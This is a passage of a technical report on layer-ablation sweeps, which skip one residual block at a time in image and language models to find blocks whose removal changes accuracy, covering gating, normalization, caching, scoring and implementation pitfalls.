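# Skipping single residual blocks in a trained network to find the layers that hurt accuracy

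## What a residual block does and what happens when it is skipped

A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which computes an adjustment to its input and adds it to that input. The design became popular in 2015 as a way to train very deep image classifiers, and the transformers behind today's language models also use it. Because each block only adds to its input, an experimenter can skip one block in a trained network and still run all the others. This report uses "sweep" to mean skipping each block in turn and measuring accuracy each time. A sweep shows which blocks the network can do without, and occasionally finds one whose removal seems to improve accuracy.

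### The block, the stream and the gate

Let $h_{i-1}$ be the vector (the list of numbers) that reaches block $i$, and let $f_i$ be whatever that block computes. With a gate $g_i$ on the block's output, the update is

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + g_i f_i(h_{i-1})$$

The trained network has $g_i = 1$ everywhere. Setting one gate to 0 skips that block, so $h_i = h_{i-1}$ and the next block receives the skipped block's input. Values between 0 and 1 scale down the block's contribution without removing it. The running sum $h$ is called the residual stream, a name that comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it.

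In a convolutional residual network, the stream is a grid of feature values over the image, and $f_i$ is usually two or three convolutions (small filters that slide over the grid) with normalization and a simple non-linearity between them. A few blocks, called downsampling blocks, also reduce the grid's resolution and increase the number of features at each position. The old $h$ then has the wrong shape to be added to the output of $f_i$, so the shortcut applies a projection to it. Skipping a downsampling block removes $f_i$ but keeps this projection.

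A transformer keeps one stream vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between tokens, and the MLP half (a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately. Both halves add to the stream, so an experimenter can gate either half or the whole layer. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) writes the halves as separate residual branches and counts the normalization at the start of each branch as part of $f$. Under that convention, setting $g = 0$ removes the entire block, including its normalization.

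Some recent models do not fit the equation exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight language model, describes several parallel streams $X$, updated by $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$. Here $A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $C_l$ spreads the output back over them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. A gate on $F_l$ still works, but setting it to zero gives $B_l X_l$ rather than $X_l$, so the "skipped" layer still mixes the streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream.

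*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses another variant, Attention Residuals, which replaces the sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs and computes the weights separately for each token. A block in such a model can be skipped in two ways. The experimenter either sets the block's output to zero, in which case the zero vector still takes a share of the weight, or removes it from the average, in which case the remaining weights increase to make up the total. These give different networks, so anyone reporting a sweep on such a model has to state which method they used.

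The procedure has several names. Researchers who work on image models tend to call it layer deletion or a lesion study, a term from the neuroscience of brain damage. "Knockout" comes from genetics, where experimenters disable a gene to see what function is lost. Interpretability researchers often call it "zero ablation" because the experimenter replaces the block's output with zero. For a plain residual sum, all these names mean setting $g_i = 0$.

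### A three-block example

Take a network whose stream is a single number. It starts at $h_0 = 1$, and the blocks are $f_1(h) = 2h$, $f_2(h) = -h$ and $f_3(h) = h - 1$. The network answers "positive" if the final sum exceeds 0. Here is the complete sweep:

| Blocks running | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0 | −1 | not positive |
| Block 1 skipped | 1 | 0 | −1 | not positive |
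| Block 2 skipped | 3 | 3 | 5 | positive |
| Block 3 skipped | 3 | 0 | 0 | not positive |

If the right answer is "positive", block 2 hurts on this input, since skipping it corrects the answer. Skipping either of the other blocks leaves the answer wrong. With block 2's gate set to $g$, the final sum is $5 - 6g$, so lowering the gate slightly, from 1 to just below 5/6, is enough to correct the answer.

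Block 2 adds the exact negative of its input to the residual stream, which sets the stream to zero. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of similar behavior in real transformers, where some attention heads and MLP neurons seem to clear parts of the stream by writing the negative of what is there.

Skipping block 1 changes nothing in the sweep because block 2 erases block 1's contribution. This doesn't make block 1 redundant. When block 2 is also skipped, the network's final value is 5 with block 1 and 1 without it. A block's score therefore depends on which other blocks are running. In real networks, later blocks can also change their output in ways that compensate for a skipped block.

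A single input is also not enough to show that a block is harmful, because that depends on the task and the examples. Suppose the task is to tell whether the starting number is positive. The full network always ends at −1, so it scores 50% on a set of examples that is half positive. Without block 2 it ends at $6h_0 - 1$, which gives the right answer for everything except positive numbers up to 1/6, so block 2 is harmful on this task. On a set containing only negative numbers, skipping it would change no answers. On a task where "not positive" is always right, skipping it would make the network wrong for every starting number above 1/6.

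### The experiments of Veit, Wilber and Belongie

The test was used on highway networks slightly before it was used on residual networks. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) introduced highway networks in *Training Very Deep Networks*. Learned gates in these networks control how much of its input each layer transforms and how much it copies. In 50-layer networks, the researchers closed all the gates of one layer at a time, so that the layer only copied its input, and measured performance on the training set. More layers mattered when the task was harder. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about 60% of the layers had almost no effect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, removing any of roughly the first 40 layers did noticeable damage.

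Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, brought the test to ordinary residual networks, and theirs is the study that later work usually cites. They began by substituting each block's equation into the next. For two blocks this gives

$$h_2 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$$

At each block, a signal can go through $f_i$ or around it, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ possible paths. Skipping a block removes the half of these paths that go through its $f_i$, leaving $2^{n-1}$. A conventional network without shortcuts has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks that path.

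The three-block example has eight paths. The four that bypass block 3 carry the values 1, 2, −1 and −2. The four that go through it carry the same values, and block 3 also adds its constant of −1, so the total is −1, as before. The four paths through block 2 sum to −6, so skipping that block raises the result from −1 to 5. The four paths through block 1 sum to zero, so skipping it leaves the result unchanged.

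For the main experiment, Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it in the standard way, without preparing it for missing blocks, and then measured test error with each block deleted on its own. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, a conventional design without shortcuts. They gave every layer 128 channels so that they could remove any layer and still connect its neighbours.

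Deleting any single layer from VGG raised its error to about 90%, which is chance level for ten classes. Deleting a single block from the residual network usually had no noticeable effect. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, whose removal modestly reduced accuracy. A 200-layer network with 66 blocks, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, behaved similarly, though removing its downsampling blocks hurt accuracy more.

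They went on to delete several randomly chosen blocks at once. Error rose smoothly with the number deleted and stood at around 0.2 after ten deletions. Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop, which is generous: their full 54-block model has an error of 6.10%, so the error had roughly tripled. At twenty deletions they report a severe drop. (The paper also says that ten deletions leave about a millionth of the original paths. $2^{44}$ out of $2^{54}$ is about a thousandth.)

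A third experiment swapped random pairs of blocks with matching shapes. Unlike skipping, this changes the order of the blocks but still runs all of them. Error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. *No Free Swap* (2026) distinguishes exchanging two layers, as Veit and colleagues did, from copying one layer's weights over another's, and finds that the two tests can give very different results about which layers are equivalent.

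Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, and more than 95% of the paths in the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To study training, Veit and colleagues sampled 1,000 paths of each length and measured how much gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust weights) reached the input. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. After they multiplied it by the number of paths of each length, nearly all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

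A new network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that it learned mainly from short paths, reached 5.96% error, against 6.10% for the full model. The difference was not statistically significant. A network trained with stochastic depth, which drops random blocks during training, was only slightly more resilient to block deletion than the ordinary network, mainly at the downsampling blocks.

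The paper attributes the robustness to short paths. After $d$ deletions from $n$ blocks, the fraction of paths of length $x$ that survive is $\binom{n-d}{x}/\binom{n}{x}$, which falls quickly as $x$ grows. Deletion therefore removes mostly long paths, which contributed little to training. This explanation works well for a single deletion, where at least two thirds of the paths in the important range survive. It is less convincing for ten deletions, where the formula gives a survival rate of 34% for paths of length 5 but only about 1.5% for those of length 17. The paper's claim that "many" of the effective paths survive then holds only for the shorter ones.

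### Are the paths really separate networks?

The paper's title likens a residual network to an ensemble, a group of separate models whose outputs are averaged. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel objected within months in *Wider or Deeper* (2016). Splitting $f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$ into one path through block 2 alone and another through both blocks requires $f_2(a+b) = f_2(a) + f_2(b)$, which does not generally hold because real blocks are non-linear. The output of two blocks is therefore a sum of only three terms: $h_0$, $f_1(h_0)$ and $f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$. By their count, the number of sub-networks grows linearly with depth, not exponentially.

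The objection is correct. The arithmetic in the three-block example was exact only because its blocks are linear apart from a constant. In a real network, skipping a block removes its term from the sum and also changes the input to every later block. Skipping a block does remove half the paths, where a path is one combination of going through or around each block, but that does not mean half the output is gone.

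Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, give a version of the expansion that allows for non-linear blocks. They multiply every block by a common scale $\lambda$, in effect one gate shared by the whole network, and expand in powers of it:

$$h_n = h_0 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h_0) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} f_j'(h_0)\, f_i(h_0) + \dots$$

The first sum holds each block acting alone on the original input. The second holds pairs of blocks, with the later block entering through its derivative $f_j'$, which measures how its output changes when an earlier block changes its input. Skipping block $k$ deletes every term that contains $f_k$, including the pairs in which it only responds to an earlier block. Dherin and Munn present the formula as a verification of the ensemble idea, but acknowledge that the analogy is inexact because the paths share weights. The formula is of limited practical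 use for a sweep because ordinary trained networks have $\lambda = 1$, where the higher terms are not guaranteed to be small.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) explain the same results differently in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They propose that the blocks between two downsampling steps, which they call a stage, all work on one estimate. The first block makes a rough version and the rest refine it. Skipping a refining block should therefore lower accuracy only a little, and skipping the first block of a stage should lower it more, which matches the peaks at the downsampling blocks. To test this, they ran 5,000 validation images through a 50-layer ImageNet network and compared each block's output with its stage's final value. The average difference was close to zero in three of the four stages, but the fourth stage underestimated its final values.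 The spread of the differences shrank from block to block in every stage.

The reordering experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because Veit and colleagues shuffled blocks only within a stage, to keep the shapes matched. If each block refines an estimate, as the refinement account holds, then a harmful block is one whose changes tend to make the estimate worse, and training pushes against that.

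*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a measurement of this kind on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. Each layer's update to the residual stream pointed towards lower loss at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak (cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude) but far stronger than chance. This suggests that layers which hurt in general will be rare, but it is a first-order measure on general text, so a layer could easily still hurt on a narrower task.

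### The same test on transformers

Transformers mostly follow the same pattern, though the first block is usually an exception. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) removed single blocks, attention halves and MLP halves from trained vision transformers. Except for the first block, any one of them could be removed without substantial loss. Models pre-trained on larger data sets tolerated removals less well, perhaps because they make fuller use of their layers. For language, the tuned-lens paper replaced each of Pythia's 32 layers in turn with the identity, which is $g = 0$ for a whole layer. Only the first layer proved crucial. Deleting any one of the others raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) almost imperceptibly.

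Whether the effect of skipping a block is almost imperceptible depends on how it is measured. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in language models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, so in the worst case they lost more than a quarter of it. Models with more layers lost less accuracy.

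Depth matters even more when several blocks are removed at once. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024), ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, fell to nearly zero accuracy after losing a third of them, while ViT-L, with twice as many, kept about 75%. The study left the convolutional ResNet off its plot because it was much more fragile than ViT-B. This fragility seems at odds with residual networks' reputation for tolerating block removal, which came from a 54-block model on CIFAR-10.

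At the other extreme, Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed 20% of the blocks of DINOv2, a 40-block vision model, with a relative accuracy loss below 1% on ImageNet. On that model, removing whole blocks did less damage than removing individual attention or MLP halves. The choice of unit to skip can therefore change the result of a sweep, and adding the scores of a block's two halves cannot replace measuring the effect of skipping the whole block.

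### Looking for robustness and looking for harm

Veit and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could still perform well with a block removed. They were not looking for blocks whose removal helped, and they reported none that clearly did. For their question, a change in accuracy of a few tenths of a percentage point in either direction is too small to matter.

Later claims that a particular block makes a model worse depend on differences of tenths of a percentage point. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a network with 6.10% error gets 610 of them wrong. If removing a block raises accuracy by 0.2 points, the network gets 20 fewer images wrong. That difference was too small to matter in the 2016 experiment, but anyone searching for harmful blocks has to show that it is real.

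## Running the sweep step by step

A coding mistake can easily change accuracy as much as a harmful block does, so the procedure below tests the code as well as the blocks.

```
fix the model, examples, prompts, decoding settings and metrics
put the model in evaluation mode
g = [1, 1, ..., 1]

base = run(original model)              # one record per example
same = run(gated model, g)              # no-change pass
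stop if same differs from base

for each block i:
    g[i] = 0
    check that block i now leaves the stream unchanged
    result[i] = run(gated model, g)     # same examples, same order
    g[i] = 1

stop if run(gated model, g) differs from base
```

The accuracy change for block $i$ is the share of correct answers in `result[i]` minus the share in `base`. The records have to be per example because the average doesn't show how many examples were fixed or broken. On 10,000 images, a gain of 0.2 points could mean 20 fixed and none broken, or 520 fixed and 500 broken. The significance tests also need these counts.

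The prompt should stay the same throughout the sweep because changing it can change the result. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the individual weights of Qwen3-8B, a language model, and asked it questions in several languages. In Swahili, the pruned model scored 23.5 points below the full model without a worked example in the prompt, but only 5.5 points below with one. Skipping a block is different from removing scattered weights, but a sweep could well be just as sensitive to the prompt.

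### The no-change pass

The no-change pass runs the modified code with every gate at 1. For example, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran one on MambaVision, an image classifier in which some blocks use attention and others use Mamba, a kind of recurrent layer. They used 50,000 ImageNet images in a fixed order and 32-bit arithmetic. The predictions were identical to the original model's, and the KL divergence from the original outputs (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) was $8.0 \times 10^{-7}$.

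A no-change pass succeeds even if the gate isn't connected to anything, so the loop also checks that the stream after an ordinary block equals the stream before it when $g_i = 0$. The last line of the procedure catches gates that the code failed to restore.

Generated text is harder to reproduce. It can vary even under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next token. The order in which a GPU adds numbers affects rounding, and a rounding difference can swap two nearly tied tokens. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a small set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the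 standard deviation was 0.83 points on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, both figures were practically zero.

So a no-change pass on generated text can fail even when the gate has no bug, and the noise can still be larger than the effect of skipping a block. To address this, the experimenter can keep the hardware and batch size the same for every gate setting and compute in 32 bits where memory allows. Yuan and colleagues also released LayerCast, a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in 32. If the results still can't be reproduced exactly, the experimenter can score a fixed text instead of generating a new one. The probabilities should then agree to within rounding error.

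### What the sweep costs

With $L$ blocks and $N$ examples, the sweep takes $LN$ forward passes, plus $N$ for the full network. The no-change pass and the final check add another $2N$. A 32-layer model and 1,000 questions therefore require 35,000 passes, or 35,000 complete answers if the task requires generated text. He, Fu and colleagues (2026) considered even $L$ passes over their data too computationally demanding, so in *POP* they estimated each gate's effect from gradients instead.

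Caching roughly halves the work when the task needs only one pass per example. Skipping block $i$ changes nothing before block $i$, so a run can start from the full network's stream at that point. Without caching, each of the $L$ runs computes $L-1$ blocks, or $L(L-1)$ in all. With caching, a run computes only the blocks after the skipped one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}(L-i)=\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

For 32 blocks that each take the same compute, reusing the full network's stream up to the skipped block reduces the skip runs from 992 block computations per example to 496. The program doesn't need to store the stream at every depth. It can carry the full network's stream forward one block at a time and, before each block, run a copy through the rest of the network without that block.

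Kousar and Zia tested seven interventions on one block, sharing the computation that comes before it. They reported that this took 14 minutes. A normal pass over the images took about 2 minutes, so seven separate passes would also have taken about 14, and by their figures sharing saved almost no time. The benefit depends on how deep the block is and whether the GPU was already fully occupied.

### Which unit to skip

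A transformer offers three obvious units. He and colleagues put the same gate on both halves of a layer:

$$\hat{y} = x + g\,\mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x' = \hat{y} + g\,\mathrm{MLP}(\hat{y})$$

With $g = 0$ the layer returns $x$. Skipping the whole layer is the right choice for finding which layers depth pruning could remove, and it needs the fewest runs, but a useful MLP half can hide a harmful attention half in the same layer.

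Gating each block's two halves separately locates an effect more precisely but doubles the number of runs. *LiteStage* (Kang, Song and Kim, 2025) splits the 22 layers of the small language model TinyLlama into 44 units this way. Testing more units also makes it more likely that one will look harmful by chance.

In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Their gains came from skipping only attention halves in the language model, and they left the image encoder alone. When they tried the MLP halves, skipping an early one or the last one made performance collapse on every task, while skipping one in the middle produced no significant gain. (They describe the damage from MLP skips as catastrophic in general in the main text, but limit the collapse to the early and final layers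 in the appendix.) This is a sensible reason to concentrate on attention when looking for improvements. But because a "layer" in their results is an attention half, their gains don't show that the whole layer is harmful.

The sweep should test every block, or the write-up should list the ones left untested. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) generally leaves out the first layer because removing it gave such poor results. This omission is harmless in a search for redundant layers, but a reader who sees only the plot could conclude that any single layer is fairly safe to remove.

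Skipping a downsampling block removes $f_i$ but keeps the projection $P$, so the check for an unchanged stream has to compare the block's output with $Ph_{i-1}$. The block's score measures what $f_i$ adds to the projected input, while an ordinary block's score measures what $f_i$ adds to an exact copy of the input, so a plot should mark the two kinds differently. Even if skipping $f_i$ in a downsampling block helps, the projection has to stay, because without it the next block would receive a stream of the wrong shape.

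### Where to put the gate

The safest place for the gate is directly before the addition, where it multiplies the finished output of $f_i$. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, removed layers from a 48-layer Mamba language model this way, by zeroing what each layer adds to the stream. Most deep-learning libraries support this with hooks, which are functions that intercept a module's output while the model runs.

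They also warn that a layer's input is the residual stream itself, so code that edits this input directly also changes what every later layer receives. To alter the input of one layer only, they first make a copy. A skip can also fail if the program saves only a reference to the stream before block $i$ and the model then adds the block's output in place. The saved "input" then includes that output, so passing it on as the skipped result does not skip the block.

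Setting a block's weights to zero looks simpler than installing a gate, but it doesn't always skip the block. Any bias that remains still adds its value to the stream. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel with a stored mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$, causes a similar problem. If the convolution before it outputs zero, the normalization outputs

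$$\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the "skipped" block adds about −0.4 to that channel at every position of every image. This happens in the original 2015 residual block, where a batch normalization comes last. The blocks that Veit and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 end in a convolution, so zeroing its weights would have given a true skip if it had no bias. Liu and colleagues set all the parameters of the attention module to zero, biases included, which also works in models that normalize before attention.

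The original residual block also applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, after the addition. When an ordinary block is skipped, this ReLU changes nothing, because the block's input has already passed through the previous block's ReLU and has no negative values. In a downsampling block, the projection can produce negative values, which the ReLU removes. The experimenter should leave the ReLU in place, since the next block was trained on non-negative input.

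### Normalization and evaluation mode

Most current language models normalize at the start of each block, so a skip removes the normalization too. The original transformer and BERT normalize after the addition:

$$h_i = \mathrm{Norm}(h_{i-1} + g_i f_i(h_{i-1}))$$

Here, setting $g_i = 0$ gives $\mathrm{Norm}(h_{i-1})$. The experimenter can keep this normalization and remove only what the block computed, or bypass it too and remove the whole unit. Bypassing it may give the next block inputs on a scale it did not receive in training. Either choice is defensible as long as the write-up states it.

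Some models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, normalize at the start and end of $f$. The gate then has to come after the second normalization. Otherwise, the normalization cancels the scaling, and $g = 0.5$ has almost the same effect as $g = 1$.

The model also has to be in evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in its batch. Each pass also updates the stored statistics, so the network changes during the sweep.

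In evaluation mode, the normalization layers use stored statistics that describe the network with all its blocks running. Skipping a block changes the inputs to every later normalization layer, and part of the lost accuracy may come from this mismatch. Re-estimating the statistics after each skip would reduce the mismatch, but it would also change the test to whether the network could do without the block after a small adjustment. Those scores don't belong in the same column as scores from a plain sweep.

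### Prompt tokens, generated tokens and the cache

A language model first processes the prompt, usually in parallel, and then generates its answer one token at a time. At each layer, it caches the key and value vectors that attention uses to access earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to recompute them. A skip can apply to the prompt, the generated tokens, or both.

He and colleagues used separate gates for prompt processing and generation, and estimated the importance of each layer in each phase for Llama-3.1-8B and a vision-language model. The last layers had importance scores near zero on the prompt and very high scores during generation. When they skipped roughly the last third of Llama's layers on the prompt only, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 79.7% to 77.3%. With ShortGPT, a pruning method that removed a quarter of the layers in both phases, accuracy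 fell to 0.4%. The two methods removed different layers, so the phases alone may not explain this gap. Still, a report that a layer is redundant is hard to interpret without knowing whether the layer was skipped for prompt tokens, generated tokens or both.

The cache works differently in each version:

- **Both phases:** The skipped layer needs no keys or values, because its attention never runs. Later layers compute theirs from a changed stream, so each run has to start with an empty cache.
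- **Generated tokens only:** The prompt runs through the full network. All the runs can share one prompt cache, which saves a lot of computation when prompts are long.
- **Prompt only:** The layer runs during generation and needs keys and values for prompt tokens that never went through it. The experimenter has to supply them somehow.

For the prompt-only version, He and colleagues apply the layer's own key and value projections to the stream entering the layer and skip the rest of the layer. This takes less than 5% of the full layer's computation. *RidgeFill* (2026) describes several alternatives from other methods, such as filling the cache from an earlier layer's output after some extra training, or dropping the missing entries. Each gives the generated tokens different information, so the score depends partly on the filling method.

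The last prompt token is a special case because the model predicts the first token of its answer from it. He et al. count it as the first step of generation and run every layer on it. When a multiple-choice question has a one-letter answer, the model predicts the whole answer from that token, so a "prompt-only" skip that includes it is a much harsher test than one that leaves it out.

A skip can also be limited to one stage of the model's answer. Kang and colleagues had TinyLlama answer in three stages, first recalling facts, then analysing the options, then giving a conclusion. Skipping layers only in the concluding stage hurt accuracy about as much as skipping them throughout, while the model tolerated far more skipping in the recall stage. They also found that skipping often made the model write longer answers with falling confidence. Length matters even if speed is not a concern, because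 longer answers are more likely to hit the token limit before reaching a conclusion.

### When a change of format looks like a change of accuracy

Evaluation programs usually score generated text by searching for a fixed pattern such as "Final answer:" and comparing what follows with the reference answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this distorts accuracy in 36 language models by comparing pattern matching with labels from a separate language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Pattern matching scored Llama-3 70B 30.4 points too low on open-ended mathematics, almost entirely because the program couldn't find the answer. It scored the 8B version 23.3 points too low on multiple-choice questions, mostly because the program found an answer but failed to match it to the reference.

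If skipping a block makes such a model write its answers in the expected format, accuracy could rise by 20 points or more without any improvement in the model's mathematics, and the block would look very harmful. Answer formatting also affects the scores of recent frontier models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which tested models on linguistics puzzles, more lenient parsing alone raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

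Shrestha and colleagues saw some of these format changes when they removed one layer at a time from three language models and tested them on mathematics, code and summarization. Without layer 24, Mistral-7B kept generating rambling text after a valid answer, although its task scores held up. Removing certain other layers led to malformed markers around its code, which can make an evaluation program reject the code without running it.

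Every record should include the raw output, the extracted answer (or a note that extraction failed), the length, and whether the model stopped by itself. A response that ends normally can still be wrong. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), nearly all the responses that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B finished normally after losing half its layers were wrong. A low repetition rate can also be misleading. According to *ShortOPD* (2026), repetition in the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose steadily over the first 12 removed layers, but with more layers gone, the text became too incoherent to form loops.

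The experimenter can also test the model without generating text. Shrestha and colleagues gave their models 200 small arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and measured only the probability of the correct digit as the next token. Removing middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered this probability sharply. The model had become worse at arithmetic itself, so a change in output format can't explain all of its losses on word problems.

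However, tests that don't require the model to generate text can miss damage. Wen and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly both in its own words and by choosing from four options. For 39% of the Swahili questions, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer but still picked it from the list. A sweep scored only by multiple choice would count those questions as undamaged. The best protection is to score the same examples both ways and look closely at any block where the two scores disagree.

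Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy and, for most of their data sets, extracted the chosen option from the model's output. Some of the gains they report could therefore come from better-formatted answers rather than more correct ones. Telling the two apart would require a record of failed extractions.

### What to store besides accuracy

Accuracy changes only when the top answer switches between right and wrong. The log-probability of the right answer changes with every shift in confidence, so it is more sensitive, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.49 on each of two images, so it gets both wrong. Skipping a block changes those probabilities to 0.51 and 0.10. Accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, but the average log-probability falls from −0.71 to −1.49.

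When Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one late attention block in MambaVision with its average, accuracy fell by 0.23 points but the average log-probability of the right class rose. The unmodified network is badly underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.61 and an accuracy of 82.2%, so changes that make its predictions more confident tend to raise the log-probability even if they cause some new mistakes.

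The rank of the right answer helps to separate these effects. Multiplying all the network's output scores by the same positive number changes its confidence but not the ranks. In Kousar and Zia's experiments, several differences in log-probability almost vanished in rank, so they were mostly changes in confidence. Rank also shows how close the model came to giving the right answer. On questions where Wen and colleagues' pruned model could recognize the right answer but no longer produce it unaided, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000, so typically only a few tokens scored higher.

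Calibration is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. It shouldn't decide whether a block is harmful, because it can improve while accuracy drops. When Kousar and Zia replaced the input-dependent settings in all of MambaVision's Mamba layers with fixed ones, calibration error fell from 21.2% to below 10%, but accuracy also fell by about a point and the network became more confident in its wrong answers.

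Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call the best choice of metric for interpretability work an open question. The choice is easier for a claim about harmful blocks, because the claim concerns a stated metric, normally accuracy. The experimenter should name that metric before the sweep and use the others to explain the result. Otherwise, a block whose removal doesn't improve accuracy can be presented as harmful because removing it improves log-probability, and with four metrics to choose from, some block will nearly always look harmful on at least one.

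### Turning the gate partway

Skipping a block compares only the gate values $g = 0$ and $g = 1$. Testing values such as 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25 shows whether the block is harmful at any strength or just too strong. For instance, the final scores of two examples might depend on one gate. Example A should have a positive score, and its score is $1.6 - 2g$. Example B should have a negative score, and its score is $0.3 - g$.

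| Gate | Score of A | Score of B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.90 | −0.95 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.70 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.45 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 100% |
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.30 | 50% |

The network needs this block, but at a lower strength. The block looks redundant in the sweep because skipping it fixes one example and breaks another, so accuracy doesn't change.

If accuracy on real data rises steadily as the gate goes from 1.25 down to 0, that is evidence that the block is harmful. A peak at 0.5 or 0.75 suggests the block is useful but too strong for this task, and a peak at 1.25 suggests it is too weak. If accuracy improves at 0 but drops at 0.5, the improvement may be luck, or the later blocks may respond to the change in a strongly non-linear way. Testing on more examples can help tell which.

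These runs need the true answers as labels. If the labels are instead sampled from the model's own outputs, the average slope of the loss at $g = 1$ is zero for every gate, a fact that He and colleagues use. With those labels, no block can appear slightly too strong or too weak, however badly it suits the task.

Trying four extra gate values on each of 32 blocks would add 128 runs, any of which could look good by chance. It makes more sense to try them only on the few blocks that stand out in the sweep, and to confirm the chosen value on the test set. Learned gates go further, since their values are learned during training.

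The "uniform scaling" that Liu and colleagues tested sets every weight in an attention module to the same number, which reduces attention to a plain average of its inputs. Despite the name, it isn't a partial gate. They report that accuracy under this change correlates strongly with accuracy under zeroing. But they correlated the accuracies themselves, not the changes from the full model, so some of the correlation must come from some tasks being easier than others under both changes.

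### Implementation faults and their symptoms

| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The gate sits on a module that the model doesn't use, or compiled code bypasses it | Every accuracy change is exactly zero and every output is identical |
| The model overwrites the saved stream in place | Skipping changes nothing, and the saved input equals the block's normal output |
| The code zeroes the stream instead of the block's output | Accuracy collapses to chance at every block |
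| The code doesn't restore the gate | Accuracy tends to worsen as the sweep proceeds, and the final check fails |
| Block numbers are off by one | In a transformer, skipping the "first" block does little harm and skipping the "second" is disastrous |
| The model is in training mode | Two runs of the full network disagree, and results depend on the batch |
| Zeroed weights leave a bias or a batch-normalization shift | The stream before and after the block differs by the same constant for every input |
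| The gate comes before a normalization | Gates of 0.5 and 1.25 do almost nothing, while 0 has a clear effect |
| The skip also removes a downsampling projection | The program stops with a shape error |
| Examples change order between runs | The no-change pass matches in average accuracy but shows many fixed and broken examples |
| Batch size or hardware changes between runs | Some generated answers in the no-change pass start identically and then diverge |
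| A skipped run reuses the full network's prompt cache | Generated answers change less than they do when the model recomputes the prompt |
| The token limit is too low | Many wrong answers stop in mid-sentence, more of them in skipped runs |
| The answer parser is too strict | Accuracy moves a lot while the log-probability of the right answer barely moves |

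## Telling a harmful block from chance

A network with no harmful blocks will usually appear to have one. Skipping a block changes some answers, and by luck more of them may go from wrong to right than from right to wrong. An experimenter who picks the block with the largest gain tends to pick the luckiest one, so its measured gain is biased upwards, an effect known as the winner's curse.

### How large a gain luck can produce

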